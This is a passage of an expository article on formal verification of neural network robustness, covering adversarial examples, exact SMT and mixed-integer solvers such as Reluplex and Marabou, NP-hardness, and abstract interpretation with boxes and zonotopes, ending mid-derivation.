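# Verifying neural network robustness: abstract interpretation, star sets, counterexample-guided refinement and PAC guarantees

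## What it means to verify that a network is robust

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network gives acceptable answers on every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tried. The most studied property is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. Image classifiers often lack it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the changes to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found changes that a person can hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. The same changes could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

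An altered input of this kind is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to produce such inputs and observed that networks misclassify them with high confidence, so a user cannot rely on a low confidence score to flag them. They attributed the problem to networks behaving largely linearly, so that many tiny changes that push the same way add up to a large one. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification from a red traffic light to a green one, though they concede that the example is arguably artificial.

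### Networks, regions and margins

A feed-forward network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers z from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. The most common function in verified networks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden layer therefore computes ReLU(Wz + b), and each entry of the result is the value of one neuron. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. W and b are learned during training and are fixed, known numbers during verification.

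Most work defines a "small change" using the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single entry of the input. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x contains every x′ whose entries each differ from the corresponding entry of x by at most ε. For an image, this means that every pixel may shift by up to ε, independently of the others. The ball is a box with equal sides, so linear inequalities describe it exactly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong et al., 2020) gives this as a reason for the distance's popularity. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai et al., 2022) warns that a negligible ε makes the result uninformative, while a very large one admits inputs so different from the original that a different answer would be reasonable.

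A network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if it assigns the correct class of x to every input in the ball of radius ε around x, which here is a box. For each rival class, let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of that rival. The network is robust exactly when every margin is positive throughout the box. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, so it has nine margins to check. Since the scores come from a linear layer, each margin is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer plus a constant. A verifier can therefore treat each margin as the network's only output and decide whether its minimum over the box is positive. Any input in the box with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample and refutes robustness.

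One can also look for the largest radius ε at which robustness holds, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) narrowed it down by checking several radii in turn. At one of their five test points, in a network of 300 neurons, they proved robustness at radius 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the maximal safe radius there lies between the two.

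### A network small enough to check by hand

The following example network makes it possible to compare verification methods on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, three hidden neurons and one margin:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1)
- m = 1.5 − h1 − h2 + h3

One may read 1.5 + h3 as the score of the correct class and h1 + h2 as the score of its only rival. The input square is the L-infinity ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). Three evaluations give a first impression:

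| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The true minimum of the margin over the whole square is 0.5, so the network is robust there. The proof has two cases. If x1 is zero or positive, then h3 = x1 and h1 + h2 = x1 + max(x1, |x2|). The x1 terms cancel, which leaves m = 1.5 − max(x1, |x2|), and this is at least 0.5 because neither input exceeds 1 in absolute value. If x1 is negative, then h3 = 0 and at most one of h1 and h2 is positive. That one equals |x2| − |x1|, which is less than 1, so the margin is above 0.5.

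### Why testing points does not settle the question

The argument by cases covers infinitely many inputs, whereas the table covers three and leaves open what happens between them. A denser grid has the same defect. Suppose someone adds three neurons to the example network and uses them to subtract from the margin the quantity

200 × [ReLU(x1 − 0.54) − 2 ReLU(x1 − 0.55) + ReLU(x1 − 0.56)].

The bracket is zero except on the thin strip where x1 lies between 0.54 and 0.56, where it rises to 0.01 and falls back. At (0.55, 0) the margin drops from 0.95 to −1.05, so the altered network is not robust. Yet on all 441 points of a grid with spacing 0.1, its margins are exactly those of the original. The strip covers 1% of the square, so 100 points drawn at random all miss it about 37% of the time. Random samples can support a claim about the fraction of inputs that fail, with a stated chance of error,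 but not a claim about every input.

Grids also quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. The same spacing in five dimensions needs about four million points, and a 28 by 28 pixel image would need 2^784 points even with only two values per pixel. Katz and colleagues raise a more basic objection to an earlier verification method that replaces the neighbourhood with a finite set of points. Its positive results hold only if the finite set correctly represents the infinite one.

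An attack is a more targeted kind of test. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, starts somewhere in the ball, moves repeatedly in a direction that lowers the margin, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. If it reaches a margin of zero or less, it has found a counterexample, and the network is not robust on the ball. If it does not, a counterexample may still exist. In the altered example, the dip does not affect the slope outside the strip, so an attack that starts at (0.2, 0) and moves in steps of 0.1 jumps over the dip.

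Trained networks can have hidden failures in the same way. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers at most other inputs. The networks contain 206 of these planted counterexamples, and the training is meant to keep the usual attacks from finding them. Someone who ran only those attacks would see no failures and might wrongly conclude that the networks were robust.

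Some tools rely on testing but report their results as proofs. One is SobolBox, an entrant in the field's yearly contest, whose developer describes it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). SobolBox samples the region, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and reports the property as proved if the resulting range of outputs excludes a violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider than the range found.

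### Why a proof attempt can fail on a robust network

A verifier has to reason about all inputs in the region together, and the ReLU makes this hard. If the input to a neuron stays positive throughout the region, the neuron is a linear function. If the input stays negative, the neuron is constantly zero. A neuron is unstable if its input can take both signs within the region, so that it is linear in one part and zero in another. All three neurons of the example network are unstable on the square, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2 and x1 ranges from −1 to 1. On the smaller box where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, all three inputs stay positive. The margin there simplifies to 1.5 − x1, which has a minimum of 0.5 at x1 = 1.

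A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the general decision problem is NP-complete. Wider regions tend to contain more unstable neurons and so take longer to verify. At another of their five test points, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1.

Many verifiers avoid the combinations by replacing the exact behaviour of a neuron with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains everything the neuron can do and may contain more. If the margin is positive over the relaxation, it is positive for the real network too. However, the margin can be positive for the real network and still be negative somewhere in the relaxation. For instance, if a verifier tracks only the range of each neuron in the example network, h1 and h2 may lie anywhere from 0 to 2 and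 h3 anywhere from 0 to 1. The relaxation then includes h1 = 2, h2 = 2 and h3 = 0, which would give a margin of −2.5. No input produces these values together, since h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The network is robust, but the proof fails because the relaxation is too loose.

### Soundness, completeness and the four possible answers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a non-robust network as robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. For Liu and colleagues, completeness means that the verifier never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when one exists. They list termination, the guarantee of finishing after finitely many steps, as a separate property. In Meng and colleagues' equivalent wording, a sound verifier misses no violations and a complete one raises no false alarms.

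Soundness matters more than completeness. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound but accept false alarms, which users must handle by other means. This is because a false alarm creates further work, whereas a false proof may put an unsafe system into service. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. It is harder to be sound and also decide many queries quickly. Meng and colleagues observe that early methods kept soundness and completeness but sacrificed reasonable running time, whereas later ones more often gave up completeness to handle larger networks.

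A query can end in four ways:

| Answer | What the verifier has produced | What a user may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | An argument that covers every input in the region | The network is robust on this region, provided that the verifier is sound and its implementation correct |
| Counterexample | A specific input in the region with a margin of zero or less | The network is not robust on this region; running it on that input confirms the failure |
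| Unknown | Bounds too loose to decide | Nothing either way; a more precise method may settle the query |
| Timeout | An unfinished computation | Nothing either way; a complete verifier may settle the query with more time |

Competition results use "unsat" for a proved property and "sat" for a counterexample because the query file describes a violation, so "unsat" means that no input satisfies the description. Some incomplete verifiers also report a violation when only their relaxation crosses the boundary. Liu and colleagues note that the property may still hold in such a case, so a violation reported without a concrete input should be treated as "unknown".

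Counterexamples are far easier to check than proofs. When two tools disagree, the competition rules that Ladner and colleagues set out require the tool that reported a violation to supply an input that violates the property. A claim of "proved" without supporting evidence has no comparably simple check, and rounding errors can invalidate the results of even a method that is sound in theory.

### Local and global robustness

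A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so proving robustness for a hundred test images gives no assurance about inputs outside those hundred neighbourhoods. Global robustness extends the requirement to all inputs, but no useful classifier on a continuous range of inputs can satisfy the plain version of it. A network that distinguishes two classes has a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

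Researchers have therefore weakened the definition. Katz and colleagues feed two copies of the network inputs that differ by a bounded amount and require each score to differ by no more than a set tolerance. This doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small input region, and they succeeded only on small networks. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) instead requires stability only around inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, which exempts inputs near the decision boundary. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses a similar restriction, on the ground that low-confidence inputs near a boundary inevitably change class when perturbed. Global verification still requires a lot of computation, and most existing tools answer local queries. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness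 of DNNs* (2026), which proposes a faster method, reports that local tools handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier global verifiers handle tens.

### ACAS Xu, the standard small benchmark

Some properties cover a particular range of situations, larger than a small ball around one input but smaller than the whole input space. The best-known collection is for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises one of five actions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its original design looks up scores in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes as too large for current avionics. An experimental replacement approximates the table with 45 networks that together take about 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of nine intervals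 of time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020). Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so the margin takes the opposite sign. Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties, each of which fixes a range of encounters and a condition on the scores. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead within the specified range. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026 it allowed 116 seconds for each query.

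These properties concern single advisories, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories and manoeuvres. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on the benchmark analyses only the network. They analysed an approximation of the full loop of advisories and manoeuvres, assuming perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they judged the system unsafe.

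## Exact solving with SMT and mixed-integer programming

An exact solver keeps both cases of every unstable ReLU, so a loose relaxation never prevents it from proving that a robust network is robust. It turns the robustness query into constraints that describe a violation and searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is robust on the region. The solver can be an SMT solver, which combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic, or a mixed-integer solver, which optimises a linear function in which some variables must be whole numbers.

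### Writing the query as constraints

Let a1, a2 and a3 be the inputs to the three ReLUs of the example network. The question "does some input in the square have a margin of zero or less?" then becomes:

- Region: −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- Layers: a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x1 − x2, a3 = x1, and m = 1.5 − h1 − h2 + h3
- Each ReLU: either ai ≥ 0 and hi = ai (on), or ai ≤ 0 and hi = 0 (off)
- Negated property: m ≤ 0

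Only the either-or conditions are not linear. Once someone chooses "on" or "off" for each neuron, a linear program remains, and algorithms exist that solve linear programs in polynomial time. Three ReLUs give eight patterns:

| h1 | h2 | h3 | Inputs with this pattern | Margin there | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 1.5 − x1 | 0.5 |
| on | on | off | only (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
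| on | off | on | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | 1.5 − x2 | 0.5 |
| on | off | off | −x2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| off | on | on | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ −x2 | 1.5 + x2 | 0.5 |
| off | on | off | x2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| off | off | on | only (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| off | off | off | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No pattern allows m ≤ 0, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the network is robust. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90. A practical solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

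Verifiers usually postpone choosing whether each ReLU is on or off. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) describe the basic loop in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. The verifier first solves the linear constraints without the ReLUs' either-or conditions. If these constraints have no solution, the property holds. If the verifier finds a solution that also satisfies every ReLU, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks one ReLU, creates an "on" query and an "off" query, and repeats the procedure on both.

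### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, the 2017 solver of Katz and colleagues, is also designed to avoid splitting. Its name is short for "ReLU with simplex", and it extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a tableau, which is a set of equations that express some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others. It can change a non-basic variable directly and then update the basic ones from the equations. To change a basic variable, it first pivots, which means rearranging an equation so that the basic variable swaps roles with a non-basic one. Simplex allows variables to violate their bounds temporarily and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's output to be temporarily wrong for its input, and repairs that too.

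To illustrate the steps, we can use a slightly easier query on the example network: does any input have a margin of at most 1?

1. All non-basic variables (x1, x2, h1, h2, h3) start at 0. The tableau then gives m = 1.5, which is too large.
2. The solver pivots m with h1, which gives h1 = 1.5 − m − h2 + h3, and lowers m to 1. Now h1 = 0.5. Every bound holds, but a1 is still 0, so the first ReLU is broken.
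3. The solver can repair it by lowering h1 or by raising a1. It chooses to raise a1, pivots a1 with x2 to get x2 = a1 − x1, and sets a1 to 0.5. This makes x2 = 0.5 and a2 = −0.5.
4. The other two ReLUs already agree, since a2 is negative with h2 = 0, and a3 and h3 are both 0. The solver stops with the input (0, 0.5), whose margin is exactly 1.

It never had to fix a neuron as on or off. With the original condition m ≤ 0, the same strategy fails. Lowering m to 0 requires h1 = 1.5, which x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1 give. But then h3 must rise to 0.5, and h1 to 2. That requires x1 = x2 = 1, which raises h3 to 1 and h1 to 2.5, but a1 cannot exceed 2. Other orders of repair also fail, because no solution exists.

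Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Each branch adds a bound, either a ≥ 0 or a ≤ 0, and Reluplex can often use the tableau to derive further bounds from it. In the example, once h1 and h2 are on, a1 and a2 are non-negative. Since a3 is half their sum, it is non-negative too, so h3 must be on and a third split is unnecessary. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

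### What Reluplex achieved on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first tested the solvers on eight easy queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Each query was to determine whether one output could reach a given value. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. Two of the four general SMT solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split cases.

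The ten safety properties took far longer:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the intruder is distant and slow | proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | about 110 hours |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead | proved on 42 networks | about 8 hours |
| 6: consistent advice in one region | proved on 1 network | about 50 hours |
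| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | timeout on 1 network | – |
| 8: "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a previous "weak left", with large vertical separation | counterexample on 1 network | about 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. These running times are probably outdated, given the 116 seconds per query in the 2026 competition. In 2017 they were a large advance, since earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For each property, Katz and colleagues report the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks they tested. These averages range from 21 to 69, well below the number of ReLUs in a network.

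### Learning from a failed case

When a branch fails, a solver can record why. Suppose it has split on all three neurons of the example network and reached the pattern "h3 on, h1 off, h2 off". The last layer gives m + h1 + h2 − h3 = 1.5. The query requires m ≤ 0, the two "off" choices make h1 and h2 zero, and h3 is never negative, so the left side is at most 0 and cannot equal 1.5.

The contradiction holds whether h3 is on or off, because h3 ≥ 0 in both cases. The solver can therefore record the rule "h1 is on or h2 is on", called a conflict clause, which removes two of the eight patterns at once. It can rule out the other three combinations of h1 and h2 in the same way, using h3 ≥ x1, so four refutations cover all eight patterns.

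Clause learning has long been central to SAT solvers, the programs that decide purely logical formulas, but network verifiers were slower to adopt it. Reluplex used a limited form. If a contradiction after eight nested splits follows from the first five, it undoes the last three together. *DeepCDCL* (2024) paired a SAT solver with a network verifier and solved additional linear programs in a separate thread to search for the choices responsible for a failure. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reads the clause off the proof of infeasibility, much as in the example above. The proof assigns a multiplier to each equation, and the resulting sum shows which bounds the proof needs. Bounds that come from splits go into the clause, and the solver traces derived bounds back to the splits that produced them. NeuralSAT, a leading competition tool, also learns clauses.

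Learned clauses can also be reused in later queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows that it is sufficient for the new query to concern the same network and for its input region and set of forbidden outputs to both lie within the old ones. A search for the maximal safe radius meets this condition whenever it moves to a smaller radius. Enlarging the region can invalidate a clause. On the original square, h1 and h2 cannot both be on in a violation, but if the inputs may range from −2 to 2, the input (2, 0) turns both on and has a margin of −0.5.

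### Marabou, the successor to Reluplex

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. By version 2.0 it had replaced most of the original method. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists several changes that affect the solver's search.

The first concerns the repair procedure, where Marabou now uses DeepSoI, named for the "sum of infeasibilities", in place of the individual repairs. DeepSoI adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero while keeping the linear constraints satisfied. For a ReLU with input a and output h, the violation can be measured as the smaller of h and h − a. If h is at least 0 and at least a, this measure is zero exactly when the ReLU is satisfied. The search is partly random, and it also guides splitting, since the solver splits on the neuron that most affects the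 total.

A second change makes each split faster. At the start, Marabou introduces a variable s = h − a for each ReLU, with s ≥ 0. Choosing "on" then means s ≤ 0 and choosing "off" means h ≤ 0, so a split changes only bounds and adds no equations to the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50%. Marabou also recomputes bounds on all neurons, layer by layer, at each new search state. It can use Gurobi for the whole query instead of its own search, because the two tend to do well on different queries. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, it runs the solver inside a counterexample-guided refinement loop.

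Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and first among the tools that ran without a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools, and Marabou is not among them. An eighth team withdrew during the evaluation, so Marabou may still have entered. It is not among the 13 tools of 2026 either. Work on the code has continued outside the competition with PICID, which combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver, and produces proofs that a separate program can check.

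### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program expresses the either-or condition with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Suppose the input a of a ReLU is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a binary variable d and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u × d
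- h ≤ a − l × (1 − d)

If d = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0, and the second then forces a ≤ 0. If d = 1, the second and fourth force h = a. The encoding is therefore exact. Stable neurons, whose input keeps one sign, need no binary variable. The solver can minimise m directly, which gives the smallest margin as well as a yes-or-no answer.

To find that minimum, the solver first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. Because this is a relaxation, a positive minimum for the linear program proves robustness. Otherwise the solver picks one d and examines two cases, d = 0 and d = 1.

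The quality of this first estimate depends on l and u. In the example network, a1 and a2 range from −2 to 2, and with these bounds the estimate is −0.5. With bounds of −10 and 10, the inequalities would still be correct, but the estimate would drop to −8.5. In a larger network, such loose bounds prevent the solver from closing branches early. Tight bounds also show that more neurons are stable, and stable neurons need no binary variables.

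Computing tight bounds also takes time. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic, which is fast but crude, and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined, since a tighter bound makes no difference once a neuron is proven stable. They tested how the bounds affect solving time on an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier with ε = 0.1. Solving the main program took 0.08 seconds per image on average. It took 56 seconds when they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the small ball around each one, and 133 seconds when they replaced l and u with a symmetric pair −M and M.

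Their results also show that the total number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. All four networks below classify MNIST digits, again with ε = 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained to minimise a provable error bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
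| Large convolutional, trained to minimise a provable error bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The number of unstable neurons and the number of rival classes that the bounds can eliminate before the search begins both explain much of the difference. The bounds eliminated between six and seven of the nine rivals on average on the first network, and none on the last. On that last network, the solver failed to decide about 16% of the test images within the limit of 20 minutes per image. An incomplete verifier designed for the network proved robustness for 372 images on which the exact solver had run out of time.

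When the exact solver finishes, its result shows how many non-robust images an attack missed. On a version of the small convolutional network trained for ε = 0.4, projected gradient descent showed that 39% of the test images were not robust, while the exact figure was 49%.

Tjeng and colleagues also reported searching for the nearest adversarial example two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though they took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper. Differences in the queries and bounds probably explain why Gurobi did poorly in 2017. Katz and colleagues' eight test queries constrained only an output, whereas Tjeng and colleagues worked in small balls where most neurons are stable. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, with tight bounds from its own faster methods.

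### Why no exact method can be fast on every query

The standard evidence that exact verification is hard comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check and that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

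A reduction translates any 3-SAT formula into a verification query. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give one that needs only a single hidden layer. Each of the n logical variables becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The network computes an output y from two kinds of terms:

- For each input x, it adds ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). This equals the distance from x to 0.5, so it reaches its maximum of 0.5 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
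- For each clause, it subtracts a penalty. For "A or not B or C", the penalty is ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C). With inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

The output y can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero, which means the inputs describe a satisfying assignment. The margin, defined as n/2 − y, is never negative and can reach zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether this network is robust on the box of inputs therefore decides whether the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

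Katz and colleagues had published a similar reduction with Reluplex, but it contained an error. It relied on a small group of neurons that was supposed to accept only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that the group also accepts 2ε. They correct the error, and the conclusion still holds. They also fill a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that a claimed counterexample can be checked quickly. The counterexample might need too many digits to write down, so they instead use the neurons' on/off pattern as evidence, which a linear program can check in polynomial time.

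If P differs from NP, no algorithm can decide every ReLU query in time polynomial in the query's size. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even if every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, since this also limits the number of activation patterns.

The result concerns the worst case, and networks built from logical formulas need not resemble trained ones. Tjeng and colleagues could therefore decide most queries on a network of 48,064 ReLUs in under a minute without contradicting it. The result also does not rule out a sound verifier that runs in polynomial time on every query, provided it may answer "unknown" and leave some robust networks unproved.

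## Abstract interpretation with boxes and zonotopes

Abstract interpretation produces sound verifiers that avoid the exponential search over cases but may return "unknown". The verifier starts with a set that contains the input region and pushes it through the network. The final set contains every output the network can produce on that region, so if the margin is positive throughout this set, the network is robust on the region.

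Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in the late 1970s for ordinary programs. Urban and Miné present it as a series of steps that deliberately discard information. The most detailed description of a program lists all its possible executions, step by step. The first abstraction keeps only the memory states that can occur at each point in the program and forgets their order. The second keeps only an interval of possible values for each variable. Both abstractions can add behaviours but never remove any, so a property that holds for the intervals also holds for the program. Astrée, an analyser built on this theory, checks aircraft control programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. Neural networks have no loops and allocate no memory, as Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall note in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), but they apply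 linear and non-linear operations to very large arrays of numbers.

### The soundness condition

A verifier cannot store an arbitrary set of vectors, so it works with an abstract domain, a family of sets that have short descriptions. One such description is an abstract element a, for example a list of lower and upper bounds. Its concretisation γ(a) is the set of all vectors that fit the description. For each layer f, the verifier needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that turns a description of the layer's inputs into a description of its outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the soundness condition for such a rule:

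f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every abstract element a.

The left side is the set of outputs the layer produces from the inputs in γ(a). The new description must cover all of them and may cover more.

If every layer meets this condition, the analysis of the whole network is sound. Suppose that layer g follows layer f. The set γ(f#(a)) contains every real output of f, so applying g to it gives every real output of the two layers together and perhaps some others. The soundness of g then ensures that g# covers all of these:

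g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The same argument extends to any number of layers, provided that the first abstract element covers the input region. It does not limit how much larger the sets become from layer to layer, so a sound analysis can still be too imprecise to prove anything.

Developers can therefore prove soundness one operation at a time, but they must do so for every operation a network may contain. According to *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), producing these transformers is still largely manual, and automated methods often handle only individual operators.

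### Boxes

The simplest domain stores an interval for each neuron, and the intervals together describe a box. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper bound. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Computing the intervals for the whole network takes little more computation than evaluating the network twice.

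On the example network, boxes give the lower bound of −2.5 seen earlier. The interval for each hidden neuron is exact. For example, h1 takes every value in its interval [0, 2]. All of the error comes from the final sum, because the box does not record that the three neurons depend on the same x1 and x2. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single variable. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although the difference is always zero.

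Boxes can fail even where the network is linear. On the smaller region with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, all three ReLUs are active and the true minimum margin is 0.5. The box bounds are [0.25, 1.25] for h1 and h2 and [0.5, 1] for h3, so the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 + 0.5 = −0.5.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves many of the dependencies between neurons that a box loses. It represents each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms ε1, ε2 and so on, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. Neurons that depend on the same input share noise terms. To find a neuron's range, the verifier adds up the absolute values of the weights on its noise terms. The lower and upper bounds are the centre minus and plus this total.

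*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) reproduces a small example from the first paper to use zonotopes on neural networks:

- x1 = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2
- x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3

Suppose a layer computes 2x1 − x2. Combining the weights of each noise term gives 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, which ranges from −2 to 2. A box records only that x1 lies in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3], so it gives the range −3 to 3.

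This step is exact for every affine layer, which multiplies its input by weights and adds constants. If the matrix M holds the coefficients of the noise terms and the vector v holds the centres, the layer Wz + b turns M into WM and v into Wv + b, and the new zonotope contains exactly the layer's possible outputs. On the smaller region above, all ReLUs are active, so the whole network is affine and the zonotope gives the true minimum of 0.5.

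A ReLU is unstable when its input *a* ranges from *l* to *u*, with *l* < 0 < *u*. Its graph then bends at zero, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly, so the analysis must approximate the ReLU. The usual rule encloses the graph between two parallel lines.

1. The upper line joins the end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is s = u/(u − l), and its equation is h = s(a − l). The graph of the ReLU curves upwards, so it stays on or below this line.
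2. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin, so its equation is h = sa. Because s is between 0 and 1, sa is at most a when a is positive and at most 0 when a is negative. The graph therefore stays on or above this line.
3. The vertical distance between the lines is −sl, or −ul/(u − l), which we can call b. Every point between them has the form h = sa + b/2 + (b/2)ε, where ε is a new noise term between −1 and 1.

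The first part, sa, keeps all the noise terms of a and so preserves the link to the network's inputs. Any slope between 0 and 1 would give a sound pair of lines, but u/(u − l) minimizes the gap between them. For a ReLU with l = −2 and u = 2, the gap is 1, compared with 2 for a slope of 0 or 1.

### The zonotope bound on the example network

The input square is itself a zonotope, with x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. The first layer gives a1 = ε1 + ε2, a2 = ε1 − ε2 and a3 = ε1. All three ReLUs have a slope of 0.5, and each adds one noise term:

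- h1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3
- h2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4
- h3 = 0.25 + 0.5ε1 + 0.25ε5

In the margin, the terms with ε2 cancel and those with ε1 partly cancel:

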